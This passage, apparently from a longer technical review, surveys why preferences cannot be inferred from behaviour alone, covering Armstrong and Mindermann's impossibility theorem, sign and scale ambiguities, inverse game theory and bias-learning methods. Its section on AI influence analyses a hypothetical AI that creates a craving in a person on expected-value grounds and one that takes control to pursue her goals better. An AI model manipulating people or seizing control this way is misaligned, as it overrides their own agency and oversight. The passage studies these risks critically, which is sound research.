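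Now take someone who likes being a member. Joining is worth 1 to her, and exercising is worth −1 because it brings no later benefit. The first person assigns the same values when she chooses, so the two behave identically at every β. (With β = 1, each joins 73 per cent of the time and, once she is a member, exercises 27 per cent of the time.) But if we count future rewards in full, exercising is worth 14 to the first person and −1 to the second. An AI designed to correct for impatience therefore can't tell from their behaviour which of them is impatient.

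Skalse and Abate prove that this problem extends beyond gyms. In nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best plan under exponential discounting. This holds for every exponential discount factor except the one equal to the weight she gives the next step relative to the present one. The AI is assumed to know her discount function and β exactly, so better modelling of her impatience wouldn't help, but observing a different situation might. If the benefit came immediately after the exercise, the first person would usually exercise and the second usually wouldn't.

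### What she wants, or what she believes

Rawat and Rust add that even if a person is rational, her behaviour can't reveal her preferences, beliefs and discounting all at once without some restriction on them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker in which Alice has a full house and calls when she could have folded. Only one possible hand of Bob's would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently.

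If Alice wants money, she must be judging by the cards, which make it likely she is ahead. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she must be judging by his confidence, which suggests she is behind. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is rational under both. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. But this works only if we assume she then acts sensibly, and most of their paper is about what happens without that assumption.

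### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function R and a planner p. R gives a number to every action in every state, and p turns a reward function into a policy, so her own policy is π = p(R). The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. They suppose that the AI knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It can therefore predict her perfectly and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

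Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. A daily smoker may love smoking, wish to quit or care only about stamps, and each of these preferences leads to daily smoking under some planner.

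Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it is, but it has a real consequence for Bayesian inference. To learn R from a policy, an AI needs the likelihood

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

which depends on a prior over planners, P(p). Usually enough data will overwhelm a prior. Here, two pairs that produce the same policy give the same probability to everything she does, so their odds after a million observations are the same as before the first.

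The AI can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. The regret of a policy is how much less the person gets from it than from the best policy for her. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns −10 and the AI's policy earns 4, a regret of 6. If her reward function is really −R, the best policy earns 10 and the AI's earns −4, a regret of 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, which is the most that any policy could lose, so one of them must be at least half of that. In general, for any policy π the AI might follow,

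$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

The bound and its proof come from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which is about an AI that sees rewards through an unreliable signal. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper (2018) objected that going from unreliable signals to unknown planners added little, which seems fair. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the idea to smaller sets of candidate reward functions. If a reward is available in one of two states and the AI doesn't know which, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half of what it could have earned.

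These are worst cases. An AI that considers R much more likely than −R can still expect to do well by pursuing R, so it matters a great deal whether the AI has a good reason for that belief.

### Explanations that fit anyone

Scientists also must choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and they often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more original contribution is to ask whether an AI could do the same. They measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes both. A typical simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit.

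Three very odd explanations are always among the simplest, or close to it:

| Planner | Reward function | An AI that believed this would |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | have no reason to prefer any outcome |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | see nothing in her behaviour to correct |
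| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | want to prevent everything she does |

The odd pairs are simple because we can build each one by adding a few instructions to the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function compatible with her policy. The first added instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which produces the policy. The rest turn the policy into an odd pair, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to each action it contains. If the additions take at most c bits, the odd pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. This holds for any person, however complicated, because the odd pair reuses the program that generates her behaviour.

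The same method can also replace a sensible planner p and reward function R with −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is again at most c bits longer. In the softmax model, this is the scale ambiguity with a factor of −1, since reversing the sign of every utility and changing β from 1 to −1 leaves every probability the same. Modellers exclude this by requiring β to be positive. That is surely right for most people, but it assumes that they tend to choose what is better for them.

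### How small is the difference?

Both results depend on the programming language. A language could be designed to encode the sensible pair as "0" and give every other pair an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the operations in their proofs never add more than c bits, and they leave the reader to judge which values of c are low enough. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper bound, which the later version doesn't give.

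If a prior halves for every extra bit, a gap of 5 bits makes the simpler pair 32 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 100 bits makes it about 10³⁰ times as likely. A few lines of ordinary code could easily take 100 bits. A simplicity prior could therefore still reject an odd explanation that had been shown to be within 100 bits of the simplest.

The objection is weaker against the reversed pair. A program that looks for the largest number can look for the smallest without being longer, and "the café is worth 3" is hardly shorter than "the café is worth −3". The gap may then be only a few bits. At odds of 32 to 1, an AI that gains 10 by being right and loses 10 by being wrong can expect to gain 9.4 from pursuing R. But however long it watches her, it will still assign a 3 per cent chance to her wanting the opposite.

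Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously help. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to recompute the person's policy for each action it considers, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to speed up the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd pairs, but a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others could still qualify, because its complexity could be divided between the two in any proportion.

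### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

A simplicity prior favours an odd explanation over the sensible one only if the sensible one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is, but they haven't proved it. In the submitted version of their paper, they derived a formal result from the assumption that a description of a person's biases adds a lot of information to her policy. The reviewer who questioned the constant also found this assumption unjustified, but raised the paper's score after the authors explained it. In the later version, they present the claim as a conjecture and give three arguments for it.

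A sensible account of a person's preferences and rationality must contain a huge amount of detail about her errors. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of such effects in every situation. But her policy, which specifies how she acts in each situation, already includes the resulting behaviour, so it is very complex too. The detail counts against the sensible account only if it adds to what the policy contains.

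People who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. This is the paper's best argument that a judgement about rationality adds something to a description of behaviour. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If a person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, settled which of their choices were errors, we might expect more agreement. However, people see only a small part of anyone's policy, and they may reason badly about it. If the brain works by consulting something like a reward function and planning with it, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain both the reward function and the planning procedure. The odd explanations would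 then be slightly longer than the sensible one, which is consistent with the theorem.

Finally, they note that thousands of years of thought about rationality haven't produced a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. This is only weak evidence that no simple way exists, since nobody has had a complete human policy to work from, and no general method can find the shortest program for such a policy.

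Experiments can separate competing explanations in physics, so the argument does not make physics impossible, as one might object. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that then happens, and a program could generate the list from the real laws. But such a law would not help predict what happens from a different starting state, which experiments can test. Armstrong and Mindermann's AI already has full information about what a person would do in every situation, so no further experiment on her behaviour could separate the candidate explanations of it.

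The conjecture may well be right, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the reversed pair is close in length to the sensible one whether or not the sensible one is the shortest. Later work has generally accepted the conclusion. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for instance, cites it as a reason to learn how people behave from tasks where their rewards are known.

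### Why more situations don't help

Watching a person in new environments can reveal her preferences when the AI knows her planner, because each environment tests the same reward function in a different way. When the AI doesn't know her planner, any reward function can fit her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. If Alice knows Bob's cards and calls with the winning hand, we conclude that she wants money. But an Alice who wants to lose would also call if her planner were anti-greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the least reward. Observing her in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because it only adds states to her policy, and the theorems already apply to a policy that covers every state.

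These results don't affect an AI that only has to predict a person's behaviour, because all the compatible pairs of preferences and rationality predict the same behaviour. An AI that plays against her and knows its own payoffs can therefore choose its best response without knowing which pair is right. It can't do this in an assistance game, because its payoff there is her reward function.

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges that the impossibility result can seem of little practical interest, since it is usually obvious what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people interpret each other using shared assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an AI would need to get them from somewhere. They are easy to overlook because people apply them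 without effort, much as they recognise a face without being able to say how.

### When the AI can change her behaviour

The ambiguity becomes more dangerous if an AI can influence the person. Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10 by her present preferences, but the AI could instead make her crave something that is easy to supply. The AI assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to the hypothesis that she would truly want the craving satisfied in that situation. If the hypothesis is true, the result is worth 100. If not, it is worth 9.5 by her original preferences. The expected value of creating the craving is therefore 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than 10, so the AI creates it. Her behaviour afterwards can't disprove the hypothesis, because she would pursue what she craves whether or not she truly wanted it.

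Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a person isn't fully rational, the AI has a reason to take control even when it is certain of her reward function, since it could pursue her goals better than she does. Preventing this would require representing how much her own control matters, which they admit their model cannot do. They see a mild version of the problem in advertising systems that push people into buying a product and then infer from the sales that people like it.

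## What further assumptions or data make preferences recoverable?

An AI can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person usually gets what she wants or wants the opposite and usually fails. To infer her preferences, it needs an assumption or another kind of data that distinguishes these two cases. Several methods add a lot of structure but still need a separate, often unstated assumption to rule out the second case.

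### Fixing the size of the payoffs

Suppose Row wins a prize x from Column if they play Up and Left, and a prize y if they play Down and Right. Otherwise no money changes hands. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game. Let u be the probability of Up and l the probability of Left. If both players follow logit QRE with the same β, taking logarithms gives two linear equations:

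$$\beta\,[\,l\,x-(1-l)\,y\,]=\log\frac{u}{1-u},\qquad \beta\,[\,u\,x-(1-u)\,y\,]=\log\frac{1-l}{l}$$

If Row plays Up 51.1 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 26.1 per cent, the solution is βx = 3 and βy = 1. The first prize is therefore three times the second, whatever β is. If the modeller also knows that the prizes add up to 8, they must be 6 and 2, and β must be 0.5.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* extends this to larger zero-sum games, where each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. The modeller has to know the length of the vector of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The weights and β are then unique if and only if the equations contain enough independent information to determine every weight (the rank condition) and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. In the prize game, the rank condition fails if u equals l, because the left-hand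 sides of the two equations are then identical.

Preferences are recoverable here largely because payoffs are restricted to known features. A game with ten actions for each player has 100 payoffs but gives only 18 equations. The simulated games had five features, so there were only five weights to find.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equations but takes β as known. Its method needs only the rank condition, and if that fails, it returns the whole set of payoffs that fit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* compares the two methods on simulated play with a true β of 0.5 and weights of length 1. The average error in the weights was 0.12 for the blind method and 0.14 for the known-β method with the correct β. The known-β method's error rose to 0.50 when the assumed β was twice the true value, and to 1.04 when it was half.

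These last two errors are almost entirely errors of scale, since just halving every weight gives an error of 0.5 and doubling every weight gives an error of 1. The blind method makes the same kind of error if the modeller gives it the wrong length. In this comparison, knowing the size of the payoffs is therefore as useful as knowing β, but a designer may not know either.

Knowing the length doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, because if every weight changes sign, the length stays the same and the equations still hold with a negative β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* excludes this explanation by requiring β to be positive. Knowing that the prizes add up to 8 would also exclude it, because the reversed prizes add up to −8, but that amounts to assuming that the players like winning.

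### Changing the AI's own play

A person and an AI are unlikely to have the same β, and if we don't assume they do, the person's choices in the prize game give only one equation. The AI can get a second by changing how it plays. Suppose the person plays Row and knows how often the AI will play Left. When the AI raises the probability of Left from 26.1 to 50 per cent, she raises her probability of playing Up from 51.1 to 73 per cent. The new equation is β(x − y)/2 = 1, and together with the first it again gives βx = 3 and βy = 1.

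*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of learning in games where a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. The leader chooses its actions partly to learn from the follower's response, and weighs that against the payoff it loses by exploring. In simulations, a leader that explored this way reached equilibrium sooner.

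Noise in the follower's choices can make her preferences easier to infer. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls this the "blessing of bounded rationality". In the prize game, a perfectly rational Row would switch from always Down to always Up once the AI played Left more than 25 per cent of the time, and the AI would have to search for that point. If Row is noisy, the AI can infer the ratio of the prizes from her responses to almost any two frequencies of Left. But it still has to assume that she chooses the better action more often, since a person with the opposite preferences and a negative β would respond in the same way.

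### Paying people for known goals

Experimenters who estimate β in a laboratory avoid the scale problem by setting the payoffs and assuming that they measure what the person values. If a person chooses 10 points over 8 in 73 per cent of trials, her β is 0.5 per point. For most people, this assumption also excludes the reversed explanation, which would require them to dislike money.

Assuming that she wants only money is less safe. Suppose one option pays her 10 and another player nothing, while the other pays them 8 each, and she picks the first 60 per cent of the time. If she cares only about her own money, her β is about 0.2. If she values the other player's money at 0.2 times her own, the first option is better by only 0.4, and her β is about 1. The experimenter can check by adding choices that affect only her own payment, then using softmax to estimate both her β and how much she cares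 about the other player from the two kinds of choice together.

When the goal is known, choices can also reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a model of tennis in which the server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on what the server could believe, the choice of serves shows how the server judges the chances.

A designer can rarely set the payoffs in the situations where an assistant will work. A β estimated in an experiment may not apply to those situations, because β varies from game to game.

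### Learning the whole planner

A more ambitious approach is to learn how a person plans from tasks where her goal is known, then use this to infer her goals in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on twelve simulated people who moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards. One planned perfectly, and five had a bias, such as a short planning horizon, hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of the first six.

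In the first method, a neural network learned to predict behaviour from reward functions, using 7,000 examples that included both. The researchers then froze the network and, for 1,000 further tasks, adjusted the rewards until its output matched the person's behaviour. In the second method, no rewards were known, so the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner. The researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

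They scored each method by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages of their published scores:

| How the AI modelled the person | Six people without noise | Six noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned from a perfect start | 87% | 86% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
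| Network trained to be perfectly rational | 87% | 47% |
| Exact planning, without a network | 96% | 48% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 3% | 3% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network instead of exact planning, but the table supports that only for people without noise. For noisy people, exact planning did far worse than either learned planner, although an exact planner fitted to their noise might have done much better.

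The last row shows what happens without an assumption that excludes the reversed explanation. The AI assumed only that a person plans in the same way in every task, which is also true of someone who minimises the reversed rewards. The rewards it inferred had almost nothing to do with the true ones. Yet this version predicted the actions of all twelve people better than any other. For the perfect planner, it was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the next best. A designer who chose between the methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have chosen this one.

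Known rewards exclude the reversed explanation because people in the data move towards them. Starting the network as a perfect planner usually excludes it too, because the network would have to change a great deal to seek the worst outcome. But no real person will supply 7,000 complete policies with known goals, and Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

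An AI may be unable to infer a person's preference even if it has learned her planner perfectly. Suppose it learned, by watching the walker in the earlier example pursue known goals, that she looks only four steps ahead. It would still have to watch her set off from somewhere closer to the viewpoint to find out whether she likes it.

### Choosing from a short list of biases

An AI needs much less data if it considers only a few kinds of error. The model by Evans and colleagues allows for noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, whether or not the person foresees her own changes of mind. It infers her preferences and errors together.

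In one test, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and takes a detour to a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues, which includes it, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because it can explain the detour as a way of avoiding temptation. This probability rises if the modeller's prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely, so the result depends partly on a prior that three trips provide too little data to correct much.

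Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgements of 50 people, 54 per cent of whom thought she preferred the café. They describe this as a majority agreeing with the model, but 27 out of 50 could easily be due to chance. Their 95 per cent margin of error, 7 points, is about half what it should be. Agreement between the model and other observers also doesn't show that either is right about her.

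A short list can still leave several explanations open. Suppose the detour also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The person may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. If the model assumes that she thought it was open, it infers that she likes noodles, but if it assumes that she knew it was closed, her route gives no evidence about whether she does. Telling her that the shop is closed and watching her next trip would help to distinguish the two explanations.

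*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds inattention to the possible errors. Someone who walks into a box may not mind hitting it or may not have noticed it. For each simplified picture of the scene that a person might have in mind, the method computes how she would move. It then searches for the attention biases that make her actual path most probable.

Evans and colleagues exclude the reversed explanation by restricting their noise parameter, which is the same as β, to values from zero to infinity. Their list of biases doesn't exclude it, because every explanation on the list would have a reversed counterpart if β could be negative.

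### Testing for a bias

An AI can also change what happens to a person and see how she reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks among options that either work or fail. The AI sees only her choices. Suppose she mistakes one failure in five for a success, so that options that work 50 and 75 per cent of the time seem to her to work 60 and 80 per cent of the time. She will then behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do work 60 and 80 per cent of the time. However long the AI watches, it can't tell these two users apart unless it knows how often the options work.

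The result is different for a strong form of confirmation bias, in which a user is more likely to overlook a failure the surer she is that an option works. Suppose a user has seen an option work nine times and fail once, and the AI now makes it fail ten times in a row. An unbiased user lowers her estimate of the option's success rate from 90 to 45 per cent and will probably try something else. Suppose a biased user's chance of noticing a failure is the square of the failure rate she expects, so it starts at 1 per cent. She has about a 95 per cent chance of overlooking all ten failures. If she does, she remembers them as successes, raises her estimate to 95 per cent and stays with the option.

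The test doesn't work for every bias. A user who overlooks some successes but never a failure reacts to the ten failures just as an unbiased user does. The test also can't rule out a user who sees the failures correctly but likes them, because she would stay with the option too. Biechy and colleagues exclude her by assuming that users seek success. Running the test means deliberately making the user fail ten times, which an assistant would need a good reason to do.

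### Asking people what was a mistake

A person's behaviour usually doesn't show which choices she regrets, but she can say which ones she does. If a driver stops for doughnuts and later calls it a mistake, an AI has a reason to choose a route that avoids the shop next time. Trusting what she says is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation only if people are mostly truthful and right about their own mistakes.

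Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that an AI can simply adopt people's judgements of their own rationality. These judgements can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, describe a more specific problem, in which people adjust their preferences to justify what they have already done. Someone who has paid for a ticket may drive through a snowstorm to the game and say that he loves the sport. On this theory, the need to justify buying the ticket affects both his decision to drive and what he says, so both can mislead an AI in the same direction.

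An AI that overestimates how candid people are about their mistakes will infer too much from their silence. Suppose it assumes that a person will admit to 70 per cent of her mistakes and wrongly call 10 per cent of her good choices mistakes. If she visits the doughnut shop ten times and never mentions a mistake, the AI will raise the odds that she wanted those visits by a factor of about 59,000. If she in fact admits to only 20 per cent of her mistakes, it should raise them by a factor of about 3. An AI can reasonably give some weight to an admission, but it should be much more careful about drawing conclusions from silence.

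Similar judgements affect how language models learn from people's comparisons of their answers. The standard method uses one fixed β for all comparisons, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing it to counter bias. A lower β makes a comparison count for less, and a β of zero discards it. But someone first has to decide which comparisons are suspect, and they can't do that from the comparisons alone.

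Armstrong and Mindermann also consider inferring preferences from how a person reaches a decision. They write two short programs for Alice's poker hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but in the first Alice wants to win and in the second she wants to lose. An observer can tell the two apart only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really is that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. An observer who mistook her chance of losing for her chance of winning would infer the opposite preference.

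### Assuming only that play is close to equilibrium

Some methods avoid describing people's errors in detail. Given the observed play x, *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* chooses the payoff parameters θ that minimise

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i \max_{a_i}\bigl[u_i(a_i,x_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x;\theta)\bigr]$$

Each term is the most that player i could gain by switching while the others kept to their observed play.

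Scale is a problem here too. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that if every outcome has a payoff of zero, any behaviour is an equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss* excludes this case by requiring, for instance, that the parameters be non-negative and add up to 1.

The researchers tested the new method on simulated markets with 20 firms, adding random errors to the equilibrium quantities. An older method, which requires each player's incentives to balance exactly, became much less accurate once the errors exceeded about 5 per cent, while the new method got worse only gradually. With noisy data, more observations improved the new method but made the older one worse. Because the errors were centred on the equilibrium, the test doesn't show how accurate the new method is when errors are biased.

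The method can go badly wrong when noise moves the equilibrium. In the matching pennies game from the section on QRE, where Row's prize is 9 and β is 1, Row could gain 0.23 by always playing Up. If the prize were 2.2, Row would be indifferent between Up and Down and could gain nothing. Column's possible gain is the same in both cases. The method therefore gives 2.2, the same wrong answer an observer would reach by assuming exact Nash play. This fits one of the paper's results, that the new method has no advantage over the older one when each player's payoff is linear in that player's own action. In this game, Row's action is the probability of playing Up, and Row's payoff is linear in it.

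An AI can also keep all the payoffs that fit the observed behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) works out how much data it takes to estimate the whole set of payoffs compatible with exact or approximate Nash play. Keeping them all avoids false confidence, but the AI still needs a way to choose when different payoffs in the set favour different actions.

Assuming that people play close to equilibrium usually excludes the reversed explanation, because play that is good under one set of payoffs is bad when the sign of every payoff is reversed. In the matching pennies game with the prize of 9, reversing Row's payoffs would raise Row's possible gain from 0.23 to about 1.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a person who is still learning has an average shortfall from the best option that shrinks to zero. This has the same effect, because she then can't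 keep choosing the worst option forever.

The exception is exact Nash play in which both players randomise over all their actions. They are then indifferent between those actions, and they remain indifferent if every payoff changes sign, so the reversed payoffs also fit their play perfectly. Requiring the parameters to be non-negative would exclude the reversed payoffs. That requirement is reasonable for a firm's production costs, but an AI can't assume that a person likes long walks if it is trying to find out whether they do.
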